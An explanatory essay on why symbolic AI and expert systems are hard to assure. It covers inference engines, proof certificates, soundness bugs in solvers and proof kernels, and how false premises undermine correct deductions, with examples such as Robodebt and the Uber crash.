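# Why symbolic AI and expert systems are hard to assure

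## What is symbolic AI, and what does it mean to assure it?

Symbolic artificial intelligence is the branch of AI in which a program uses a general inference procedure to derive conclusions from explicitly written facts and rules. It dominated the field for decades, and its best-known products, the expert systems of the 1980s, applied the rules of human specialists to tasks such as medical diagnosis and fault-finding. In machine learning, by contrast, a program adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of training examples, and nobody writes down the reasons for what it then does.

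In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that symbolic AI is the safer choice where failures hurt someone, even though people can read its rules and check its logic. Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, work on the kind of engineering that keeps aircraft and nuclear plants from failing. Judging their objection requires knowing how a symbolic program reaches a conclusion and what engineers mean by assuring it.

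### Facts, rules and an engine

A symbolic system of the simplest sort has a rule base, which is a collection of if-then rules, and an inference engine, which is the program that applies the rules to the facts. Take a car with five rules about braking:

1. If the radar reports an object in the lane ahead, then there is an obstacle ahead.
2. If there is an obstacle ahead and it is nearer than the stopping distance, then a collision threatens.
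3. If a collision threatens, then brake hard.
4. If the road is icy, then do not brake hard.
5. If the radar reports no object in the lane ahead, then hold the present speed.

Suppose the sensors supply two facts, that the radar reports an object in the lane and that the object is nearer than the stopping distance. When the engine runs forwards, it looks for rules whose conditions are all among the facts. On the first pass only Rule 1 qualifies, and the engine adds "there is an obstacle ahead" to the facts. That completes the conditions of Rule 2, so the engine adds "a collision threatens" on the second pass and "brake hard" on the third. The run ends after a fourth pass finds nothing new.

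When the engine runs backwards, it starts from a goal, such as "brake hard", and searches for a rule with that conclusion. It finds Rule 3, which applies if a collision threatens. Rule 2 concludes that a collision threatens if the distance is short and there is an obstacle ahead. The short distance is already a fact, and Rule 1 concludes that there is an obstacle ahead if the radar reports an object. The radar does report one, so the goal follows.

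Both directions agree here. If we add the fact that the road is icy, the forward run derives both "brake hard" and, by Rule 4, "do not brake hard". The backward run with the goal "brake hard" never uses Rule 4 and returns yes.

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, give an exact version of the forward run. A rule is a set of premises P with a conclusion c. If F is the set of starting facts and X the set of statements reached so far, one step of inference produces F ∪ X together with every c whose premises all lie in F ∪ X. The closure is the smallest set that contains the facts and to which a further step adds nothing. It follows that new facts can never remove a conclusion, which is why ice on the road does not cancel "brake hard". Alglave and Cousot also leave room for contradiction: the rules may support a statement, its negation, both, or neither. (Many practical engines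 add some strategy for choosing between rules that compete.)

Expert systems are one kind of symbolic AI. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, describes them as programs that hold knowledge about a specialised field in explicit form, with a separate component that reasons from it. In Rushby's example, a conventional program needs one instruction to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius and another to convert back, whereas a knowledge-based program can hold the single statement C = (F − 32) × 5/9 and work out either temperature from it. Rushby separates "surface" knowledge, the rules of thumb that experts use, from "deep" knowledge, a model of how the thing works. The braking rules are surface knowledge, while the physics of tyres on ice would be deep knowledge.

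Theorem provers are another kind. They start from axioms and search for a proof of a given statement. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic or other mathematical theories. Either solver can replace the braking engine. To check whether "brake hard" follows from the rules and facts, a user gives the solver both, along with the statement "the car does not brake hard". If the solver finds that these cannot all be true together, "brake hard" follows.

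### Valid, sound, complete

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. Rule 1 can supply an argument that is valid and not sound:

> Whatever the radar reports in the lane is an obstacle. The radar reports a steel drain cover in the lane.
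> Therefore the drain cover is an obstacle.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, because cars drive over drain covers all day, and a car that brakes hard for one on a motorway may be struck from behind. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion by luck, so finding the false premise removes the reason for believing the conclusion but does not refute it.

Logicians also apply "sound" to procedures, in a different sense. A sound procedure derives only what follows from its premises, and a complete procedure can derive everything that follows from them. Both are properties of the engine and do not depend on whether the premises are true. Given the false premise about radar reports, a sound procedure will derive the phantom obstacle every time.

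"Complete" has a second sense. A rule base is complete if it has no gaps, where a gap is a possible input for which the system needs a conclusion but the rules give none. The braking rules have a gap. If an object is in the lane but farther away than the stopping distance, only Rule 1 applies, and the car has no instruction about its speed. A complete procedure doesn't help, because the rules contain no conclusion about speed for it to derive in this case.

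### What assurance requires

Assurance, as Bloomfield and Rushby define it, is the process of justifying a claim that a system will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them no more often than a stated, very low rate, such as once in a million demands. Making a braking system more reliable does not assure it unless the team can also justify a bound on how often it fails. The claim also has to name the failure. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) insists on explicit claims because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For example, a car may very rarely brake too late for a pedestrian but often brake unnecessarily for drain covers.

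Verification and validation both go into the justification. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, for instance that the program computes the stopping distance by the formula in the design document. Validation shows that the specification is right about the world and the need: that the formula still holds on wet asphalt with worn tyres. In principle, Bloomfield and Rushby observe, engineers can carry out verification with perfect accuracy. Validation is a different matter, and they count the assumptions about a system's environment among the most difficult and fault-prone parts of the whole undertaking. (Usage varies. In 1988 Rushby used "validation" for testing the finished code against the user's original requirements.)

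Engineers set out the result as an assurance case, in which a main claim is supported by subclaims. Each subclaim rests on further subclaims or on evidence such as measurements and experiments, with an argument for every step. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in part of one such case, about whether an AI model would help cyber attackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. A deduction from seven uncertain premises requires similarly high confidence in each premise, if the doubts about them are independent.

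### Why testing is not enough

Testing can provide much of the support for modest claims about a system, but assurance is harder when failures must be extremely rare. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about ninety minutes each, and derive a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours.

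Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much a clean test record can show. Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−λt). A tester with no prior opinion about λ watches the system run for t₀ hours and sees no failure. The clean record makes small values of λ more plausible than large ones. Averaging e^(−λt) over the values of λ, each weighted by its plausibility after the test, gives

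chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running another thousand, but only a one in ten chance of running another nine thousand. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would first require a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

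Aircraft do get certified, though, and their safety record is good. The formula applies to a tester who knows nothing else about the system, but the engineers of a flight-control computer know a great deal. Suppose they have examined its design and construction and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. By a statistical argument that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, n hours without failure then make another 10n failure-free hours likely. The engineers can also build up to the full billion hours over time. A small fleet in its first year might need confidence for 10⁵ hours, which takes 10⁴ hours of testing, and a first year without failure then supports the claim for the second. The argument depends mostly on the prior confidence, which has to come from something other than the tests.

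Faster computers have changed this less than one might hope. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic message still held after twenty years. Engineers could by then simulate very long tests cheaply, but the doubt had shifted to whether they could trust the test equipment and the "oracle" that decides if each test has passed. Littlewood and Strigini also disowned the hard numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. The strength of the claim that can be supported depends on the system and on the evidence its makers can collect.

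### The appeal of readable rules

Strong assurance therefore depends on knowing why a system works in both tested and untested circumstances. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is infeasible for most machine-learning components, because engineers don't understand in detail how the trained weights produce the behaviour.

Symbolic AI seems to have the advantage here. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) says that people can generally explain the conclusions of knowledge-based systems, because the symbols are distinct and the language that combines them has a formally defined meaning. Rushby reported in 1988 that programmers generally considered the declarative style of rules more "perspicuous", or easier to understand, than ordinary code. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, expects people to keep needing symbolic descriptions to verify and regulate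 AI, even where machines use them less and less internally. If the car brakes, an investigator can explain why by listing the two facts and Rules 1, 2 and 3, but could not get a comparable explanation from a table of neural weights.

Such a list shows how the system reached its conclusion, but not whether the premises are true. Sun, though sympathetic to symbols, accepts this limit. A traffic light compresses the positions, speeds and intentions of everyone at a junction into three colours, and reasoning about the colours cannot recover the lost detail. An inference can therefore be correct within the model but wrong about the road. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 1993 about mathematical proofs, which apply to a formal description of the product and its environment, whereas the product itself has to work in the real world.

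Someone who reads rules one at a time also learns little about their joint effect. Most drivers would accept Rule 3 and Rule 4 individually, and the clash between them becomes obvious only when there is a stationary lorry on an icy road.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's claim

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can guarantee the validity of some methods of automated deduction, such as solvers that produce certificates (records of their reasoning that a small independent program can check). Their objection begins with the premises, which consist of axioms about some part of the world and observations of its present state. The conclusions can be no better than these premises, and the axioms may come from an informal or empirical model that nobody has validated.

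Bloomfield and Rushby also treat limited computing resources as a threat to soundness. Deduction generally takes exponential time or worse, meaning that the work can multiply with each addition to the problem, so a system with a deadline may have to accept a partial analysis. This stretches the term "soundness", because an engine that stops early leaves conclusions underived but does not produce an unsound argument. Missing a conclusion can still be dangerous. If the braking engine runs out of time after its second pass, it has established that a collision threatens but has not issued a command to brake.

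The last part of the claim concerns rules taken together. Bloomfield and Rushby write that in the expert systems of the 1980s, individually reasonable rules could be collectively inconsistent or incomplete and so give faulty output. They name this as one reason those systems died out. Rushby's 1988 report quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who found that rules obtained by studying people turn out "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Modern symbolic AI uses better technology, but Bloomfield and Rushby write that the challenge to assurance remains largely unchanged and that combining symbolic AI with machine learning does not solve the problem.

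All of this comes from a short passage in a report of more than sixty pages, which Bloomfield and Rushby first issued in July 2024 and revised in June 2025. Most of the report deals with machine learning and with simpler "guard" programs that check a system while it runs. The passage contains no theorem or study. They cite one work on certificates and one on expert systems, and otherwise rely on their own judgment. The passage's claims also need different kinds of support. It is true by definition that a valid argument can have false premises, but how much computation deduction takes has to be established by mathematics and by measurement on real problems. Why expert systems declined is a historical question, and the passage gives it only one sentence and one citation, which do little to settle it.

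## Can the deduction itself be trusted?

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some automated deduction can be guaranteed. The guarantee comes from splitting the work between two programs, a large, complex solver and a small checker that verifies each line of the solver's certificate. However many faults the solver has, a false conclusion gets through only if the checker is also faulty.

### How a SAT solver refutes a formula

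A SAT solver works on clauses. A clause is a list of statements joined by "or", each of them a variable or the negation of one, and the solver has to make every clause true at once. Take two variables, x and y, and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Suppose the solver first guesses that x is false. It then propagates, which means it looks for clauses with only one statement that could still be true. Clause 1 is one of these, so y must be true. Clause 2 then fails, because x and "not y" are both false. The solver traces this contradiction back to the guess and learns a new clause, Clause 5, which consists of x alone.

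The solver withdraws the guess and propagates again. Clause 5 makes x true, Clause 3 makes y true, and Clause 4 fails. This second contradiction does not depend on a guess, so no assignment satisfies all the clauses, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

On a large formula, the solver makes many guesses before it reaches a contradiction. It then learns a clause that rules out the failed combination of guesses and every later one that repeats the same mistake. The braking question needs no guessing. If the solver receives the two facts, Rules 1 to 3 and the statement "the car does not brake hard", propagation repeats the steps of the forward run and ends in a contradiction.

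### From an answer to a certificate

When a solver answers "satisfiable", it can supply the assignment, which anyone can check by substituting the values into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer has no assignment to check, so as a certificate, solvers also log the clauses they learned, in order, ending with the empty clause, which no assignment makes true.

The checker tests each new clause by supposing that everything in it is false, propagating, and expecting a contradiction. In DRAT, a widely used format, the checker has to find for itself which clauses to propagate. In the later LRAT format the certificate lists them. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives the LRAT certificate for the four clauses above, and it has two steps:

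- Step 5 adds "x", with the hint 1, 2. Suppose x is false. Clause 1 makes y true, and Clause 2 fails.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 makes x true, Clause 3 makes y true, and Clause 4 fails.

These steps repeat the solver's run without the guesswork. (Both formats also allow a kind of step whose clause does not follow from the formula. Such a step can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, so the final verdict stands.)

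An LRAT checker does no searching, which keeps it small enough for people to prove it correct. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes the development of proof formats up to LRAT and its verified checker, which is written in the theorem prover ACL2. It also reports that, with the solver CaDiCaL, checking an LRAT certificate is now faster than solving the problem.

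Philipp had AI agents write another verified checker and prove that, if it accepts, the input file contains a well-formed formula and that formula is unsatisfiable. The checker accepted all 206 certificates in a test collection, the largest of them 4.6 gigabytes. No human reviewed the code. The proof reduces the need for review, but a user still has to trust the compiler, the tools that checked the proof and the few lines that print the verdict. When Philipp's project deliberately swapped two exit calls in an early version, the altered program still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it had rejected.

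Checkers without such a proof have worse faults. Philipp reports that lrat-check, which comes with the popular tool drat-trim, accepts an empty clause with no hints at all. It therefore accepts a proof that the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" are unsatisfiable, although making y true satisfies both. Drat-trim itself reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so −010 becomes −8, which lets someone get a false certificate accepted.

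### How far certificates reach

An SMT solver's reasoning is harder to record. Its SAT component treats "x > 0" and "x < 0" as two unrelated true-or-false variables, so a separate arithmetic component has to supply the clause that at least one is false. A certificate must justify that clause, the solver's initial rewriting of the problem, and the particular cases it draws from "for all" statements.

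As of November 2026, according to Philipp, the existing SMT checkers either were unverified and skipped some steps or covered only part of what a solver does. Philipp's project extended the solver Z3 to write fuller certificates, and its verified checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 packages of program code. This result is narrow because the packages were the project's own examples and checkers, and the agents had designed the certificate format to cover them. The checkers return "not certified" for queries that use strings or the theory of arrays, which is inconvenient but lets no false conclusion through.

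Provers for first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", can reach a similar standard through a proof assistant. This is a program for writing formal proofs, with a small core, the kernel, that checks every step. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration in algebra, describes tools that call an outside prover and rebuild its certificate as a proof in the proof assistant Lean. Users then have to trust Lean's kernel but not the outside prover.

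### Wrong answers from leading solvers

This checking is justified because solvers have had serious bugs. Researchers have tested them by fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many generated inputs. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) describes a fuzzer that altered existing formulas and ran them on seven mature solvers, without using information about the solvers' internal workings. The fuzzer found 29 previously unknown critical bugs, which lead to unsound results.

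*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a simpler method that found more bugs. The fuzzer took existing formulas and replaced an operator with another that fits the same types, such as "less than" with "at least". A year of testing Z3 and CVC4, two of the most widely used solvers, found 819 separate bugs that the solvers' developers confirmed. Of these, 184 were soundness bugs, including 27 in CVC4, and much of the rest were crashes and other less serious problems. Of the 819 bugs, 489 appeared in the solvers' default modes.

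Five years later, researchers were still finding bugs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had a language model read the documentation of newer solver features and write programs that generate fragments of formulas. Their fuzzer cut pieces out of existing formulas, inserted the fragments, ran the results through several solvers and looked for disagreements. It found 45 bugs in Z3 and in CVC4's successor, cvc5. The developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Four were soundness bugs.

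These counts are not failure rates. Fuzzers deliberately generate strange formulas, so the campaigns don't show how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer, which we would need to know to support a claim such as "once in a million demands". The drop from 184 to four doesn't measure an improvement either, because the campaigns differed in length and in the features they tested.

The inputs that trigger wrong answers can be quite simple, though. Philipp asked Z3 for a set B that contains 0, lies within {0, 1, 2, 3}, and whose union with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} qualifies, but Z3 answered "unsatisfiable". If a solver made a similar mistake on the braking question, the car would brake hard even though its rules did not require it.

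### Bugs in the kernels

Trust in a proof assistant depends almost entirely on its kernel, so a soundness bug there is more serious. It lets someone prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Several such bugs were discovered in 2025 and 2026.

In September 2025, the proof assistant Rocq (2025), formerly Coq, fixed a faulty check on recursive definitions that had led to inconsistencies. OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-72714* describes another fault, present up to version 9.2.0. Inside a module, a user can switch off one of the kernel's safeguards against paradox, and it should switch back on when the module closes. Rocq reported that the safeguard was back on, but the kernel kept working without it.

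On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found using the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program could have used cruder methods anyway. The next bug was more serious. According to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, on 25 July. The proof was false and depended on a flaw in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. The developers pushed a fix for the flaw an hour after receiving a report of it.

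One defence is to run a second checker written by other people. According to the notes on the repair from Lean (2026), the independent checker nanoda did not have this flaw. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the flaw and an unrelated bug in nanoda, so that both checkers would accept it. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more ways to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models, and nanoda had also accepted one of those false proofs. A more thorough defence is to verify the checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a Lean checker written in Lean, with proofs that parts of the kernel are correct, and this work also found a soundness bug.

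These faults weaken the case for certificates less than their number suggests. Lean's developers say that all three September bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source. An engineer whose own solver writes the certificates mainly worries about accidents. An accidental error would get through only if two separately written programs both failed on the same false step, whereas an attacker can search for such a step.

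### Engines of the expert-system period

The engines of the 1980s generally offered nothing comparable. Rushby reported in 1988 that compromises made for speed could make the inference procedures of rule-based systems unsound. One of his examples comes from Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules much like those of an expert system.

Prolog answers a question by unification, which means finding values for the variables that make the question identical to a fact or to the conclusion of a rule. Suppose a program has one premise, that for every X, f(X) is the father of X. A user then asks whether anyone is his own father, that is, whether some Y is the father of Y.

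1. The engine lines up "f(X) is the father of X" with "Y is the father of Y".
2. The first places match if Y is f(X).
3. The second places then match only if X is also f(X).
4. The "occurs check" looks for X inside f(X) and finds it. No finite expression can equal a larger expression that contains it, so the match fails and the answer is no.

An engine without the occurs check accepts the match in the third step. It sets X to f(X), which amounts to the endless expression f(f(f(…))), and answers that yes, someone is his own father. The premise is true and the conclusion is false. With the drain cover it was the other way round, because there the engine reasoned correctly from a false premise. The check takes time, since the engine has to search through each expression before giving it to a variable, and Rushby wrote that Prolog interpreters always left it out. (Many Prolog systems now offer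 it as an option.)

His other example is the "cut", an instruction to commit to the present rule and ignore the alternatives. Suppose a programmer gives the braking car two rules, in this order:

- Rule A: If the road is icy, the stopping distance is 100 metres, and look no further.
- Rule B: The stopping distance is 40 metres.

When the road is icy and a user asks "What is the stopping distance?", the engine returns 100 metres, because the cut in Rule A stops it from trying Rule B. But when the user asks "Is the stopping distance 40 metres?", the engine returns yes. Rule A's conclusion doesn't match 40, so the engine skips that rule, including its cut, and goes on to Rule B.

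Rule B is false as a statement about icy roads, and the programmer was relying on the order of the rules to keep the engine from applying it there. One can't judge such rules as statements, because their meaning depends on what the engine does with them. Rushby compared the tools for building expert systems to the programming languages of the 1960s, whose designers had cared more for "power" and "convenience" than for exact meaning. The lack of exact meaning also rules out a certificate, because a checker needs a precise definition of a permitted step, and Rushby found little work on defining one for these systems.

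### What a certificate establishes

A certificate that passes a correct checker establishes that a conclusion follows from particular formulas, but those may not be the formulas the user had in mind. Philipp describes a solver called Sundance that ignored commands to withdraw earlier assumptions. Given a problem whose only contradiction lay in a withdrawn assumption, it returned "unsatisfiable" and wrote a certificate. The verified checker accepted the certificate because it was a correct proof for the problem with the withdrawn assumption still included.

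Some certificates also contain premises that the solver never derived. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) reports an exhaustive search in which a program added clauses to the problem during the search. These clauses do not follow from the original formula, so they enter the certificate as "trusted additions", which the checker accepts without proof.

People also make translation mistakes. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for writing formal proofs, reports that the system disproved 22 statements in collections of problems meant to be provable. Most of the errors were in the formal wording, not the intended mathematics. In one Putnam competition problem, the task was to prove that f(1/2) is irrational, but the formal version had "f 1/2", which Lean parses as half of f(1).

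*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested the same limit by planting errors in formal models of games. A Python checker and a Lean-based procedure each rejected all 12 invalid certificates, but neither detected any of the errors planted in the games' rules. The kernel can also accept a theorem that holds only because its premises contradict each other, and it took a separate audit to find six theorems that were empty in this or a similar way. Likewise, if the rules for a lorry ahead on an icy road conflicted, a solver could produce a correct certificate for "brake hard" and another for "do not brake hard".

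## What if the premises are false?

Even a perfect certificate takes the premises as given. They can fail in several ways, and the remedy depends on the kind of failure.

### False rules

The simplest failure is a general rule that is wrong in ordinary cases. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives the example of traffic lights that sense waiting cars with metal detectors under the road. Their designers assumed, in effect, that every waiting vehicle contains enough iron to trigger the detector. Bicycles don't, so a controller that follows its program perfectly can leave a cyclist waiting at a red light.

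Australia's Robodebt scheme had the same kind of fault on a national scale. It calculated correctly from a false rule, although it was simple automation, with no theorem prover or expert system. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only an annual total. The scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each one.

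Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the other thirteen fortnights while receiving benefits. Averaging the year's $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 each, so the calculation shows thirteen fortnights of undeclared income and a debt to the government. The division is correct, but the premise that people earn the same amount every fortnight is false for those with casual or seasonal work, who are among the most likely to need benefits. The Royal Commission into the scheme concluded in 2023 that it was neither fair nor lawful.

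### Exceptions nobody wrote down

Other rules hold in every case their author had in mind but fail in one the author didn't foresee. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. According to Smith, the people who met to assess the threat dismissed it because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and Khrushchev happened to be in New York.

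An engineer can add "unless the echo comes from the moon" to the rule, but that only deals with the exception that has already caused trouble. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called the general difficulty the qualification problem. He gave the example of a rowing boat, which will take people across a river if it has oars, the oars are unbroken, they fit the rowlocks, the boat doesn't leak, and so on, with no obvious end to the list.

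Smith finds the same difficulty in a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer specifies a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum of 200 watts, a price and a volume. Nothing in the contract rules out a very cold plastic bag, or a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would also fail to meet the contract if the customer put a running toaster inside. People supply the missing conditions from common sense, but a program has only the conditions someone wrote down.

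A rule with an unstated exception is strictly a false rule, because "always" allows no exceptions, but it is harder to fix than other false rules. Officials could have replaced Robodebt's averaging with actual payslips, whereas nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a boat. McCarthy himself proposed letting a program assume that nothing is abnormal unless it can show otherwise. This keeps the rules short, but the program then draws conclusions from missing information.

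### Missing knowledge treated as a denial

Under a common convention called the closed-world assumption, whatever a program cannot derive is false. This works well for a railway timetable, because if the timetable lists no train at three in the morning, there is no train. Prolog uses the same idea for negation. It tries to prove P and accepts "not P" if the attempt fails.

In the braking example, Rule 5 tells the car to hold its present speed if the radar reports no object in the lane. Suppose the programmer treats that condition as met whenever the system can't find the fact "the radar reports an object". This gives the right result when the radar is working. But if mud covers the radar or its cable comes loose, the fact is also missing, and the car holds its speed even if something is in front of it. Rule 5 is correct as written, but it relies on the unwritten premise that the radar would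 have reported any object that was there, which is false in this case.

Under the closed-world assumption, a new fact can also remove a conclusion, whereas in the forward run of the braking rules new facts could only add conclusions. For example, the system withdraws "hold the present speed" as soon as the radar recovers and detects a lorry. A user who relies on such a conclusion is relying on the list of facts being complete as well as true.

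### Wrong observations

Good rules can also produce false conclusions when the observations are wrong. Smith mentions a faulty chip that inserted random digits into another American warning system's count of approaching missiles. In a separate incident, an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape of a full-scale Soviet attack onto a backup computer. When the main computer developed a problem, the backup took over automatically, and the simulated attack briefly passed for a real one.

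Observations can also be too unstable to use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a March 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road. The car's radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2. It then alternated between the two, settled on a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, changed to "unknown" at 1.5 and returned to a bicycle at 1.2. Because the classification kept changing, the tracking software never worked out her path, although the sensors had been detecting her for several seconds. Perfect braking rules would not have helped much, because they need as input the fact that something is moving into the lane.

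### Formulas that miss their author's meaning

An author may also have the right idea about the world and write down something else. In Smith's example, a programmer wants a program that splits a number into two smaller factors, and specifies it like this:

> Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

The programmer writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, and given any other number, it returns 1 and that number. The proof is correct, because 1 × 14 is 14. The programmer then adds the condition that neither A nor B may be 1, and the new program returns −1 and −14.

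People and language models both easily make small errors of this kind when they write formulas. The errors are also hard to spot by reading, because a reader who knows what the author meant tends to see that meaning in the formula.

### Why validation has no mechanical test

A program can check a deduction because it only has to compare formulas with each other. To validate a premise, someone has to compare a formula with the world. A program can't do this directly because it can receive only a description of the world, such as a measurement or a table of past cases, and that description also has to be validated.

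Smith explains this with three boxes in a row: a computer program, a model and the world. The model is the simplified picture of the world that the program works with, such as one in which traffic consists of lumps of metal. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and formulas relate to a model. In Smith's view, they have no theory of how the model relates to the world, and most failures come from that second relation. He therefore wanted computer scientists to call what they prove "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since such a proof shows only that a program agrees with another formal description. Simulations have the same problem, because the designers build them from the same model. If they forgot the moon when they wrote the warning system, they will probably leave it out of the simulation too.

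Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety, takes a similar view in a column that egdaylight quotes in a blog post. She thinks virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, proving that a program meets its requirements would not prevent most of these accidents.

A solver can do part of this work by checking whether the premises contradict each other. If they do, at least one must be false, although a person has to find out which. Finding no contradiction is much less informative, because false premises can be consistent with each other. For example, "Every road user is made of metal" is false but contradicts nothing else in the traffic-light program.

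Engineers can also test a premise by measurement, for example by counting how often radar echoes turn out to be drain covers or by measuring stopping distances on wet roads. But a general rule covers cases nobody has observed, so measurements can make it more credible without proving it. The limits that Littlewood and Strigini found for testing whole systems therefore also apply to testing premises.

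### How the doubts add up

A deduction may use many premises, and each brings its own doubt. Suppose it uses n premises and a reviewer puts the chance that the first is false at d₁, the second at d₂, and so on. Then

chance that all the premises hold ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

Barrett and colleagues apply this "sum of doubts" bound to safety cases and list independence as one of its assumptions, but the bound does not need it. Adding the doubts counts every way a premise could be false at least once, and possibly more than once, so the sum is never less than the chance that at least one premise is false.

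The result for all the premises together depends on how their doubts are related:

| Number of premises | Confidence in each | Guaranteed minimum | If the doubts are independent | If all stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0% | 37% | 99.9% |

If each of a hundred premises is 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from 0 to 99%, so there is no guaranteed minimum above 0. The probability is 0 if exactly one premise must be false but nobody knows which. It is 99% if the only possible cause of any false premise is a single mistake, such as a wrong measurement of tyre friction, that would make them all false. If the premises are independent, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, but a reviewer would need a reason to assume independence.

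These figures can make a deduction look worse than it is. Only the premises it uses count, so a system with a thousand rules may still reach a particular conclusion from five premises, as the braking engine did with three rules and two facts. A conclusion may also be true even though a premise is false. Barrett and colleagues point out another problem, which is that every extra uncertain claim lowers the total, so an author who writes down twenty assumptions gets a lower score than one who makes the same assumptions without stating them. They describe Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy, which is to raise the figure by hand for the more thorough argument, but this reintroduces the personal judgment that the numbers were meant to limit.

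Even so, the percentages are far from what assurance requires. They are not directly comparable with a failure rate, because a 1% doubt about a rule does not mean the rule will fail in one case out of a hundred. Suppose instead that a system depends on a hundred rules and may fail dangerously once in a million demands. If an error in any rule is dangerous and the rules share the allowance equally, each may err only once in a hundred million demands. Under the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, each rule's share is 10⁻¹¹ per hour, or one failure in a hundred billion hours. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a rule would have to be observed without error for that long, more than eleven million years, to give an even chance that it would run without error for another hundred billion hours.

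Prior confidence can shorten the period of observation needed, as it does for aircraft. A hundred premises, each held with 99.95% confidence, would give the 95% prior confidence in Bloomfield and Rushby's example. But their method also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, and a summer of trouble-free driving is no evidence that a rule about ice is correct.

### Where verified programs still fail

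Formally verified software gives some evidence about where errors remain when the deduction is good. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that coordinate copies of data across several computers. Each program came with a machine-checked proof, but the researchers found 16 bugs.

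None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, which keep the computers in agreement, even though the researchers had spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs. Mature unverified systems have many bugs of that kind. Eleven of the bugs involved the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. Two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. The tool bugs belong with the faulty solvers and checkers, but the other 13 came from premises that were false, incomplete or badly written.

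Some of these premises were quite basic. Verdi's developers assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. It can return only part of one, and when it did, the server crashed. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one, so a reader could see the answer to a request but not the request itself.

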